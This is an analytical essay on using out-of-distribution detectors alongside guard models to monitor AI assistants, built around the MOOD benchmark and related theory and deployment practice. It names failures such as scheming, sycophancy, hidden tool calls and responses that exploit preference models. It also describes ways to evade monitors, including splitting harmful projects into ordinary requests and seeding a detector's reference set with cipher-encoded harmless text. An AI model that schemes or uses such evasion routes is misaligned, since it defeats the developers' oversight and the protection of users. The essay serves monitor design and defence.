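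To study Mahalanobis distance, the team plotted the activations of a larger guard model, Qwen2.5 32B, along their main directions of variation. Familiar conversations fell mostly on a line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies fell near the same line, while the tool-call and insecure-code conversations were far from it. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that don't matter for its training task, so that some unfamiliar conversations look familiar.

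They also report that the detector helped most on the sets furthest from the line. This is true only of relative gains, by which a rise from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code counts as infinite. In percentage points the pattern reverses:

| Test set | Position | Guard model | Guard + Mahalanobis | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code | Far from the line | 0.0% | 3.2% | 3.2 |
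| Missing tools | Far from the line | 0.6% | 3.6% | 3.0 |
| Hidden tool calls | Far from the line | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Near the line | 55.7% | 62.2% | 6.5 |
| Controlling replies | Near the line | 86.3% | 92.5% | 6.2 |

Collapsed distinctions may explain why the detector adds little on sycophancy, but not why the monitor still misses at least 96% of conversations that look so far from the familiar ones in the plot. Very low guard scores might be offsetting their large Mahalanobis distances, as in the example with invented scores. The plot may also be a poor guide to that distance, because it shows the directions in which activations vary most, while the distance gives the most weight to directions in which they vary least.

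*Position*, a critique of OOD detectors built on classifiers, goes further and argues that a classifier trained only on familiar classes can't be expected to identify unfamiliar inputs, because it was trained for a different task. MOOD's results only partly support this. With activations from the last token of the conversation, average recall was 44.8% for the guard model and 39.4% for the pretrained model, so training the classifier helped. With activations averaged over all tokens, recall was 39.3% for both models. Feng and colleagues think the last token works best because the guard model makes its safety decision there.

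### Two detectors that did worse

The team also tried an ensemble of five guard models, using the highest of the five scores. The scores were so correlated that the ensemble behaved much like a single model. All five guard models started from the same pretrained model. Sharing a pretrained model also weakened the ensembles of preference models that Eisenstein and colleagues tested. With Qwen2.5 7B, the ensemble did beat a single guard model, but by only 1.5 points.

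In the other approach, the team trained a model to follow general instructions, gave it a written constitution, and had it rate how well each conversation complied, from 0 to 100. Average recall was 18.2% with Gemma 2 9B and 0.0% with the other five models. Recall was low because the model occasionally gave very low ratings to familiar safe conversations, so a threshold low enough to pass 99% of them also passed nearly everything else.

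Asking the model how *certain* it was about a conversation's compliance was more useful. Adding this uncertainty score to the Gemma 2 9B guard model raised average recall from 38.8% to 41.2%. The gain varied between models, and recall fell by a percentage point with the smallest, Qwen2.5 1.5B.

### Does a detector replace a bigger model?

Feng and colleagues repeated the main tests with three sizes of two model families. These averages include familiar harm, as in the paper.

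| Model | Guard model | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |

With both detectors, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard model. The perplexity detector is a second fine-tuned model, so this monitor runs two small models, but that still takes far less computation than running the guard model.

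But the small monitor wins mainly on scheming, where it caught 43.3% of conversations and the large guard model caught 24.8%. Even without a detector, the small guard model caught 35.8%, and the paper doesn't explain why it did better than the large one. The large guard model was better at catching familiar harm and much better at catching controlling replies. The result also doesn't hold for the Gemma family, where the 2-billion-parameter model with both detectors did worse than the 9-billion-parameter guard model alone.

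Mahalanobis distance helped at every size, by 2.6 to 7.6 points. Adding perplexity made little difference to the larger Qwen models but removed most of the gain for Gemma 2 27B. The team suspects that Gemma 2 27B was poorly trained, because they used the same training settings for all sizes. The rule for choosing λ could also be responsible. With both detectors, Gemma 2 27B's recall on jailbreaks rose by only 2 points, compared with 13 for Mahalanobis distance alone, as if the combined OOD score had received almost no weight.

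Mahalanobis distance is probably the better choice for a developer because it uses activations that the guard model already computes and provides most of the improvement.

### Would more varied training data do the job?

Production guard models are trained on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains. If this variety also helps them recognise new kinds of harm, they might not need a detector. Feng and colleagues tested whether it does by adding some of the seven failure sets to the training data and measuring recall on the others.

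A gain in this experiment could just mean that two sets are alike, as when training on missing tools helps a guard model find hidden tool calls. To tell this apart from a real benefit of variety, the team compared two arrangements. In the "union", they trained a separate guard model on each of the other six sets and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six models flagged it. In "all but one", they trained a single guard model on all six sets together. If the single model does better, it should be because it learned something from the mixture that it couldn't learn from any one set.

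| Test set | Guard model | Guard + both detectors | Union | All but one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 89.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
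| Average | 31.3% | 39.2% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

The mixture helped a lot with scheming and hidden tool calls, but the two arrangements performed about the same on most sets. Results for the other five models were similarly uneven. The team concludes that varied data helps with some failures, but not reliably, and that developers shouldn't depend on it alone.

This comparison is biased against variety. Each of the six models in the union is allowed 1% false positives, so together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations. The single model is limited to 1% and still has the higher average.

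The paper also doesn't compare the single model with the OOD detectors, which did worse on average. Broader training raised average recall on the unfamiliar sets by about 20 points, while the two detectors raised it by 8. Broader training also had the higher average with all six models, and the gap was smallest for Qwen2.5 1.5B (32.9% to 29.9%). Some of this advantage comes from similar test sets, as the union results show. The failures a developer has already collected will often resemble the next one too, but developers can't count on this.

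The detectors still had an advantage on jailbreaks, so the two approaches may be complementary. Feng and colleagues didn't test adding a detector to one of the more broadly trained guard models. That test would be useful to a developer with a production guard model, because the detector might have much less left to catch.

### The cost in Swahili

MOOD's harmless Swahili conversations show what each detector costs in false alarms. The thresholds stayed where they were.

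| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Average recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard + model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Even a little traffic of this kind would cancel almost all the benefit of using both detectors. If it made up 1% of harmless conversations, the combined monitor would flag about 2% of all harmless traffic, and the guard model alone catches nearly as much harm when it is set to flag that same share.

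The fix was cheap. After the team added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set, it flagged only 7.6% of the test conversations, and average recall on harm stayed the same. It may seem odd that 20 examples can matter among tens of thousands, but the formula for Mahalanobis distance helps explain it. Suppose that *m* of *n* reference conversations lie a distance *D* from the centre in some direction. The variance in that direction is then at least *mD*²/*n*, so a new conversation equally far out adds at most

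*D*² / (*mD*²/*n*) = *n/m*

to the squared distance. With 20 examples among 40,000, the limit is 2,000. Without those examples there is no such limit, and a direction in which familiar conversations barely vary can add an enormous amount.

By the same arithmetic, harmful conversations in Swahili would lose most of the distance that comes from their language. MOOD contains no such conversations, so it can't show how many the repaired detector would miss. It also can't show whether the guard model understands Swahili at all, because a guard model that passed everything in the language would get the same perfect score of 0.0%.

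The Swahili set is useful for testing false alarms because its conversations are translations of familiar ones. Language is nearly the only thing that changed, so the detector must have been reacting to it. But a change of language is a single, very large change that a developer can easily identify and collect examples for. Adding 20 Swahili examples to a reference set won't fill its other gaps.

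Later work suggests the problem is general. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on six models after collecting about 206,000 safe examples for each. Their own method first converts activations into thousands of features, of which only about a hundred are active for any one text. It then groups the safe examples into clusters and scores a new text by its distance to the nearest cluster's centre, ignoring features that are rarely active.

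This worked fairly well until the team added two harmless collections that the reference set lacked: a set of everyday sentence-completion problems and the helpfulness half of hh-rlhf. AUROC fell to 0.27–0.75, depending on the model, so with some models the detector ranked harmless texts as stranger than harmful ones. It flagged 12% to 92% of the new harmless texts.

Chen, Kur and colleagues then labelled 1% of the harmful texts and 1% of the new harmless ones and used them to rescale the scores separately in each cluster. AUROC rose to at least 0.96 on every model, and false positives on the new harmless texts fell to 4.1% or less. The rescaling works because the harmful and the new harmless texts were mostly in different clusters. However, 1% must have been more than 600 harmful texts for Llama 3 8B, because one of its clusters alone held 60,372. The labelled texts also came from the same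 collections as the test texts, as the 20 Swahili conversations did.

Thresholds set on uniform traffic also cause false alarms in other kinds of monitor. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that watches a guard model's scores for signs that the traffic has changed. Without recalibration on representative examples, its false alarm rate was 5.4 times higher on mixed traffic. MOOD's 1% threshold was set on safe conversations whose prompts all came from one source, so a real product might see a higher false alarm rate even if no one writes in Swahili.

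### Should every monitor include a detector?

Feng and colleagues conclude that OOD detection should be a standard part of monitoring. MOOD is good evidence that a detector can find harm that a narrowly trained guard model misses. It also sensibly scores monitors by the harm they catch. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023) had criticised earlier work for rewarding monitors that spot unfamiliar inputs instead of ones that catch a model's mistakes.

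The recommendation still goes further than the results support. The gain is modest, it nearly disappeared for one of the six models, and broader training produced a larger gain. The best pairings also depend on a reference set that covers almost everything harmless users do. A detector seems worth adding when someone can review the flags and the guard model already computes the activations. MOOD gives much less reason to let a detector block conversations by itself.

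Chen, Kur and colleagues are more cautious, writing that they "explicitly do not advocate" detectors like theirs as standalone replacements for supervised safety systems. On their five larger models, Mahalanobis distance caught 41% to 64% of harmful texts at a 5% false positive rate, while a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of harm caught 91% to 96%. This is consistent with the case for pairing, since Feng and colleagues never proposed using a detector alone. Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, had similarly found that detectors did very well on some tasks but that none was effective across all models and tasks. They thought the methods might suit low-stakes uses but needed further advances for high-stakes ones.

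A developer might also do better by using a recent general-purpose model as the monitor. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that such models, when simply asked whether a prompt was harmful or benign, did significantly better than specialised products such as Lakera Guard and Prompt Guard. The models that did badly when Feng and colleagues asked them for ratings were much smaller and had no safety training, so their failure is weak evidence against this option.

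In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a conversation with probabilities instead of text. They tested it on ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, and gave it no examples of them. Its median AUROC was 0.886 across 31 benchmarks. If the scores followed bell curves, Jev would catch roughly 27% of failures at a 1% false positive rate. That is no better than MOOD's guard models, although the test sets are too different for a close comparison. Jev's probabilities were also unreliable for setting thresholds until Guo and colleagues adjusted them with about ten labelled examples per benchmark.

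MOOD excludes models like Jev because their training data may already include the failures in the benchmark. This avoids contamination, but it also leaves out the monitors that developers are most likely to use.

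## Harm that looks familiar

Better monitors would catch some of the harm that MOOD's monitors missed, but no monitor can distinguish between two conversations that contain the same words. For example, a question about how long the post office will hold a traveller's mail could come from the traveller or from a burglar who wants to know how long the house will be empty. A monitor given only the question would assign both people the same score.

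### A ceiling on recall

Suppose that a share *q* of harmful conversations has exactly the same distribution as safe ones, so that safe users send the same texts in the same proportions. If a detector flags a fraction *f* of safe conversations, it must also flag a fraction *f* of these harmful ones. At best it flags all the other harmful conversations, which gives

recall ≤ (1 − *q*) + *q* × *f*

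If *q*, the share of harmful conversations that a detector can't distinguish from safe ones, is 60%, then recall at a 1% false positive rate can't exceed 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.01, or 40.6%. The detector ranks these lookalikes above safe conversations only half the time, so its AUROC can't exceed 1 − *q*/2.

| Share of harm that looks exactly like safe text | Highest recall at 1% false positives | Highest recall at 5% | Highest AUROC |
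| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 0.90 |
| 60% | 40.6% | 43.0% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 0.55 |

Loosening the threshold hardly helps, because the detector would have to flag at least 83% of safe conversations to reach 90% recall in the middle row.

The same ceiling applies to guard models and human reviewers given only the text. More context, such as the user's earlier requests, can raise that ceiling because it may distinguish some harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar.

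Nobody knows *q* for a real assistant, but a test can put an upper limit on it for one set of conversations. Rearranging the formula gives *q* ≤ (1 − recall) / (1 − *f*). The best monitor that Feng and colleagues built on Gemma 2 9B caught 70% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, so at most about 30% of those jailbreaks could have been perfect lookalikes. Low recall doesn't show that *q* is high, though. Their monitors missed nearly all the deception about tool calls, even though a person could see the error message in the transcript.

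### Every detector has blind spots

Overlap between safe and harmful text limits how well a detector can tell them apart. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves more broadly that every detector, even one with perfect knowledge of the familiar data, does no better than chance on some unfamiliar sources.

The proof depends on a detector reducing each text to a single score. The familiar texts can be grouped so that every text in a group has the same score. Suppose a new source draws from each group as often as before but always takes the same text from it. The new source is different, but its scores have the same distribution as the familiar ones, so the detector flags its texts at exactly the false positive rate.

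The argument assumes that some piles contain more than one text and that the detector evaluates one text at a time. A person who read a thousand texts from this source would soon notice the repetition. The theorem also doesn't show whether harmful conversations fall into a particular detector's blind spots. In practice, it means developers have to specify which kinds of unfamiliar text they care about, because no detector is best for all of them.

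Zhang and colleagues distinguish these limits from failures that a better model could fix, such as the image models that assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to their own training photographs. The typicality explanation requires that house numbers belong to the training distribution but are too rare to appear in a sample. They find it more plausible that the models misestimate the likelihood of those pictures.

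A developer who checked only how well a model predicted familiar data would probably miss this error. Suppose the true source picks uniformly from a million pictures, and a model spreads 1% of its probability evenly over 10,000 pictures that the source never produces. Each of those pictures then has a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 assigned to each genuine picture. Yet the model's average loss on genuine pictures rises by only 0.01 nats, from 13.82 to 13.83.

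When the sources overlap, a more accurate model can be a worse detector. Zhang and colleagues treated one image model as the true source and briefly trained a second model to imitate it. The second model detected celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true source.

### When familiar examples are enough

Most OOD detectors learn only from familiar examples. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) worked out when this can succeed. They consider a collection of possible situations, each pairing a familiar source of examples with an unfamiliar one. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the lowest achievable error in every situation.

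If the collection includes every possible pair, no such algorithm exists, again because the sources can overlap. When a text could come from either source, the best decision depends on which source produces it more often. Familiar examples contain no information about the other source, so the algorithm can't determine whether to flag the text.

Even without overlap, detection is learnable for the neural networks that Fang and colleagues studied only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text meets this condition because an assistant accepts a limited number of tokens. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so a guarantee that holds only after enough examples may be useless in practice.

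The theoretical results are better when there is a gap between the sources. Suppose every unfamiliar text is farther than τ from every familiar one. The detector can draw a ball of radius τ around each familiar example and flag anything outside all the balls. It then flags every unfamiliar text, and false alarms become rarer as more examples cover the familiar region.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that such a gap is enough even if the familiar region has no size limit, although nobody can then say in advance how many examples the detector needs. They also show that the gap is unnecessary if the sources don't overlap and one of them has a probability density that changes gradually. They suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because benchmark data has properties like these.

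No gap separates the safe text an assistant sees from the harmful text. A traveller and a burglar can ask the same question, which puts their texts at distance zero. The theorems also assume that every unfamiliar text should be flagged, so a detector that satisfied them perfectly would still flag a bread recipe in Swahili. Fang and colleagues leave open whether near-OOD detection is feasible in general. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the results to AUROC and conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

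### What distance and confidence measure

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the longer version of *Position*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that we can't determine from a distance score or a confidence score whether an input came from a different source than the training data. A distance score measures how far an input's activations are from those of the training examples, and a confidence score measures how sure a classifier is about which familiar label to assign.

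In one experiment, researchers trained an image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and its activations for the two overlapped almost entirely.

Li and colleagues measured how much information was missing by training a linear classifier on activations from both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A real detector can't be trained this way. They call the classifier's remaining error irreducible. On a difficult set of unfamiliar pictures, it was still over 5% for the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is a little too strong, since a nonlinear classifier or activations from other layers might do better.

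Often the detector had the information it needed but no way to identify which parts were useful. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated the familiar pictures from one unfamiliar set, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one unfamiliar set could make the detector worse on others. These results are consistent with the large gain that Bai and colleagues got from ten harmful prompts of the same kind as their test prompts.

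Adding an "anything else" class has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Ensembles don't solve the problem either, because their members become more certain and agree more as the familiar data grows, even though outsiders still exist.

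The paper is mostly about images. Its one language test used a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With a threshold that passed 95% of familiar examples, confidence scores missed over 95% of examples from one new collection, SNLI, and over 92% from another, about what guessing would achieve. But SNLI uses the same task and labels as the training data, so a developer might be happy for the detector to pass its examples.

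*Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports that the performance of code models fell substantially under one kind of shift, yet every detector tested on classification tasks had an AUROC below 0.59. The detectors could barely distinguish the shifted code from familiar code.

#### Would it help to drop the classifier?

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for some of these failures. Information that an image is an X-ray doesn't help a classifier sort X-rays by disease, so training can remove it. The detector then can't use that information to spot a picture of something else. An obvious response is to train a model without labels.

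Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out of Distribution Detection?*, prove that detection without labels can also fail if what the model learns is unrelated to the labels that matter. For example, an embedding model that groups texts by subject may capture little information about whether an answer is true.

Li and colleagues also reject likelihood as a general solution. By Bayes' rule, deciding whether *x* is unfamiliar requires the ratio

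p(*x* | unfamiliar) / p(*x* | familiar)

A model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator of a likelihood ratio. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, by Zhang and Wischik, defends such ratios as a principled method, but they also need a second model to stand in for the unfamiliar source. The method should therefore work to the extent that this stand-in resembles the unfamiliar inputs that actually arrive.

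#### Other replies

*OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* accepts that detectors measure how well the training data supports an input, and argues that this is useful in itself because a network needs that support to predict reliably. In a case study on outlining polyps in medical images, using detectors this way cut the expected cost per patient by more than 40%. The equivalent for an assistant would be a warning that its answer may be unreliable, which seems to fit what the scores measure better than a judgement about harm does.

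Some apparent failures are mistakes in the test. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents. Memos were supposed to be the unfamiliar class, but they were in both the model's training data and the reference set. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, AUROC rose to 0.911. Harmful conversations left in an assistant's reference set would look familiar for the same reason, and a developer can fix that by removing them.

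The correction didn't remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. Across 19 corrected tests, a classifier trained on labelled out-of-distribution examples separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels closed the gap. Balachandran regards the two papers as complementary.

### Three cases for an assistant

The post office question is the hardest case because the harm is entirely in the user's purpose. In *PROOD*, Tint (2025) proposes scoring a prompt together with the assistant's response, partly because existing methods struggle with prompts that look benign. This can help when the response reveals something the prompt concealed. It doesn't help here because the traveller and the burglar get the same correct answer. Refusing to answer would inconvenience many travellers and hinder very few burglars.

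Suppose a bank's assistant gives a fluent but false answer, telling a customer that they have 30 days to cancel a loan when the limit is 14. The sentence has the same style and subject as the bank's correct answers, and "30 days" may be correct for another product, so a detector that compares it with safe answers is unlikely to flag it. But anyone who knows the rules can see the error in the text, so the ceiling on recall doesn't apply to a monitor that can look up those rules. The developer needs a fact-checker here, and a better measure of distance is unlikely to replace one.

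In the third case, somebody splits a harmful project into ordinary requests. A person setting up a fake charity might ask for a name, a donations page and a thank-you letter, which real charities ask for too. If each request has a 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in ten independent requests is about 10%. A real charity that sends ten such requests has the same chance, so a flag doesn't help to tell the two apart. The combination might look unusual even when no single request does, but only a monitor that examines the requests together could detect that.

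People who can probe a detector can also learn to look familiar to it.

### What counts as the training data?

OOD detection assumes that we can say which data is familiar. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call it "notoriously ill-defined" even for images, since some researchers look for new classes and others look for any change that could make a model fail.

"Out-of-distribution" is even harder to define for a language model trained on most public text. Almost every conversation has a familiar subject and style but new wording, so a detector that flags anything "outside the training data" could flag nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on whether it compares wording or subject and style. The model's own probabilities don't provide a boundary, because a standard language model gives every possible text a probability above zero.

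Post-training data, the standard that Feng and colleagues prefer, is probably better. It is small enough for a developer to inspect, and it labels which words came from the assistant. A threat that is familiar only from fiction would therefore still count as unfamiliar when the assistant makes it.

Developers shouldn't treat all post-training data as safe. Safety training includes harmful requests followed by refusals, which makes the requests familiar even though a helpful answer to them would be new. A detector that scores the request and response together is more likely to flag that answer. Reinforcement learning data may also include responses that exploited the preference model. The reference set should therefore contain only conversations that someone has judged safe, or the detector will learn to accept the exploits too.

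## Acting on a flag and keeping the detector current

No reference set will cover everything that harmless users do, so a developer needs a response that does little damage when a flag is wrong. In the earlier example with one harmful conversation in 10,000, the detector raised about 222 false alarms for every correct flag. Acting on its flags is worthwhile only if

benefit per harmful conversation > 222 × cost per harmless conversation

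The benefit of acting on a flag is the harm prevented. This can be small even when the request is dangerous, because a refused user can often reword the request or try another assistant.

### What to do with a flag

| Response | What a false alarm costs | Does unfamiliarity alone justify it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | The user loses a good answer | Only if the assistant is confined to one subject |
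| Ask the user to clarify | An extra message, or a stalled job if nobody is there to reply | Yes, if the assistant may have misunderstood |
| Give a cautious reply | A less useful answer | Yes, if the caution is about reliability |
| Pass to a stronger model | Money and delay | Yes |
| Send to human review | A reviewer's time and some of the user's privacy | For a limited sample |
| Log only | Storage and some privacy | Yes, where the user's contract allows it |

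Refusal is the hardest response to justify because an OOD score doesn't identify a particular danger to weigh against the inconvenience of a wrong refusal. Anthropic can weigh the two for its cybersecurity classifiers, which do look for a particular danger. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that these classifiers will continue to block some benign uses because the company wanted a wider safety margin. Refusing also lets an attacker know that the last wording failed, whereas logging the flag silently does not.

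A clarifying question helps when a request is odd because of its wording. For example, a bank customer who used heavy slang can rephrase the request more plainly. But the question is weak protection against misuse, since a burglar can lie about why they want to know when a house will be empty.

A cautious reply might admit uncertainty, or draft an email without sending it. Such replies suit an OOD flag well, because an OOD score is better evidence that an answer may be unreliable than that a user means harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a related measure. When a classifier detects a possible attempt to generate spam or malware, the company adds instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). These instructions can address the specific problem because the classifier has identified it. An OOD flag doesn't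 identify a specific problem, so the instructions would have to be general, such as "check before you do anything irreversible".

A developer who knows what problem a flag indicates can also respond more gently. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a classifier that looks for conversations about suicide or self-harm, including fictional ones, so that the company can direct users to professional support. A novelist can ignore an offer of help, so many false alarms are acceptable. The developer can't respond this way to a conversation flagged only as unusual, because it doesn't know what kind of help to offer.

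When the detector flags a conversation as unfamiliar, the best immediate response is probably to pass it to a stronger model. If the detector flags 1% of conversations and a second pass costs ten times as much as the first, total costs rise by 10%. The stronger model should assess the request before answering it, because it could also help more effectively with a harmful one.

Anthropic does the opposite with some cybersecurity flags and passes the task to a less capable model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them gives an idea of how much this lowers performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, the cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. It also reports that every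 successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the fallback model. A weaker model limits how much help an attacker can get, but it may also be easier to fool.

Human review doesn't interrupt the user, but it means a stranger reads the conversation. It also requires reviewers who can judge what they are reading. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know Swahili needs a translation to clear a flagged bread recipe in Swahili.

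A cluster of similar flags in the logs can reveal a new use or a new attack, although logging alone doesn't prevent anything. Anthropic has agreements with some business customers not to store their inputs or outputs, except where the law or efforts to combat misuse require it, but it still keeps the results from its safety classifiers. A developer could keep OOD scores in the same way, but without the stored text, nobody could later check whether a high score came from an attack or a harmless request.

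None of these flags should count against a user's account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate users it suspects of violations, and Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break its rules. Suppose a developer treated OOD flags as violations and acted after three in a row. If flags were independent and the false alarm rate were 98.4%, as in the Swahili test, about 95% of harmless Swahili speakers would face action after three conversations, compared with one in a million harmless users whose conversations look familiar.

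A sensible arrangement lets the guard model block and sends OOD flags to a slower queue. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly divides the monitoring of the company's internal model use into offline monitoring and measures that block an action.

### The maintenance loop

Maintenance starts with people reading a sample of the flagged conversations. They add the harmless ones to the reference set and send the harmful ones to the guard model's training data. Conversations they can't decide about should go to neither. Some flagged conversations will contain harmless requests that the assistant answered badly. If the detector scores responses, these conversations should also stay out of the reference set, because the detector would then score the same mistake as familiar. Anthropic says that problems its systems flag can lead it to update the reward models it uses in training or to adjust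 the system prompt.

The developer then refits the detector and sets a new threshold. The reference set can give a rare language extra weight, but the calibration set has to match real traffic. If the old detector flagged 1% of safe conversations, a calibration set of 1,000 safe conversations should contain about ten that it flagged and 990 that it passed. If the developer instead included all 500 flagged conversations that a week of reviews found harmless, the threshold would be far too high and the detector would miss more harm.

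Before the new version goes live, the developer should test it on harmful conversations that resemble the harmless additions. If the developer has added Swahili recipes, the test should include burglary requests in Swahili. The detector will probably catch fewer of these than before, so the guard model has to work in Swahili.

Training the guard model on new harmful examples is useful, as Feng and colleagues' experiments with broader training suggest, but the developer should hold some of them back for testing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes this kind of feedback at a larger scale. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says the company used what it learned from each one to strengthen its safeguards.

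This loop misses harm that looks familiar, because reviewers only read what the detector flags. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would help, but Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that this raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern assistants.

If the detector uses the assistant's own activations, each new version of the assistant makes the old reference vectors unusable, and the developer has to run every reference text through the new model. That requires keeping the texts, which may conflict with a promise to delete users' conversations. Translated or purpose-written examples avoid the conflict but are less like real traffic.

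Monitoring can also be off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a lapse that retraining would not have fixed. A developer can guard against this by regularly sending a test conversation that should trigger a flag through every route into the model and checking that the flag arrives.

### How a reference set goes wrong

One mistaken addition can badly weaken a detector that uses nearest neighbours. In the earlier example, the reference prompts were at 0, 1, 7 and 8 on a line, and a burglary request in a cipher was at 20. If a reviewer adds that request to the reference set by mistake, its ball stretches from 8 to 32, because its nearest neighbour is 12 away. The second cipher request, at 21, is then inside the reference region. The more isolated the bad example, the larger the region it adds. T3 might still detect a difference,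 since the density at 21 would be 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the soup recipe.

Mahalanobis distance is less sensitive to a single mistake. As in the Swahili arithmetic, if *m* of the *n* reference examples lie far out in one direction, that direction can add at most *n/m* to the squared distance. Suppose ordinary conversations have a distance of about 60 and the reference set contains 40,000 of them. With one bad example in the set, a similar harmful conversation can still have a distance of up to √(3,600 + 40,000), or 209, which is easy to flag. With 20 bad examples, the limit falls to about 75, which is within the normal range.

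The detector is there to find conversations that the guard model passes, so the guard model is a poor choice for sorting flagged conversations, even though it is much cheaper than a person. If Feng and colleagues' guard model decided what to admit, nearly all the hidden tool calls that the detector flagged would enter the reference set as safe.

An attacker can also exploit the loop even if reviewers make no mistakes. They could send hundreds of bread recipes in a cipher, which reviewers would correctly judge harmless and add to the detector's data. The detector would then treat the cipher itself as familiar, and the attacker could use it for harmful requests. Limiting how many examples can come from one account makes this harder, as does testing each addition with a harmful request in the same format.

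#### Languages that wait the longest

Speakers of less common languages are affected most while the reference set is being updated. Suppose the detector raises 10,000 flags a week and reviewers read 500 of them at random. If a language accounts for 10% of the flags, they would see about 50 examples of it in the first week, more than the 20 that repaired the Swahili detector. For a language that accounts for 0.1%, they would see about one example every two weeks and need about 40 weeks to collect 20. If they chose flags by language instead, they could have all 20 within two weeks.

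The wait could be much longer if the product refuses flagged requests, because people who keep getting refusals stop using the assistant and no longer send the conversations that would fix the problem. A developer can avoid much of this by translating ordinary conversations into the new language before launch, as Feng and colleagues did to build their test, and by at first logging OOD flags in that language without refusing the requests.

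Setting a separate conformal threshold for each language would directly limit false alarms for its speakers. However, a 1% false alarm rate would require at least 99 safe calibration conversations per language, so this approach needs more data than adding 20 examples.

### What Anthropic discloses about deployed monitoring

Anthropic's main safeguards are classifiers, Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations. Sumers and colleagues developed hierarchical summarisation, described in February 2025, to find harms that nobody had listed. Anthropic had launched a feature in October 2024 that let Claude operate a computer, and the team worried about harm that was visible only in aggregate. For example, a request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or running a click farm to defraud advertisers.

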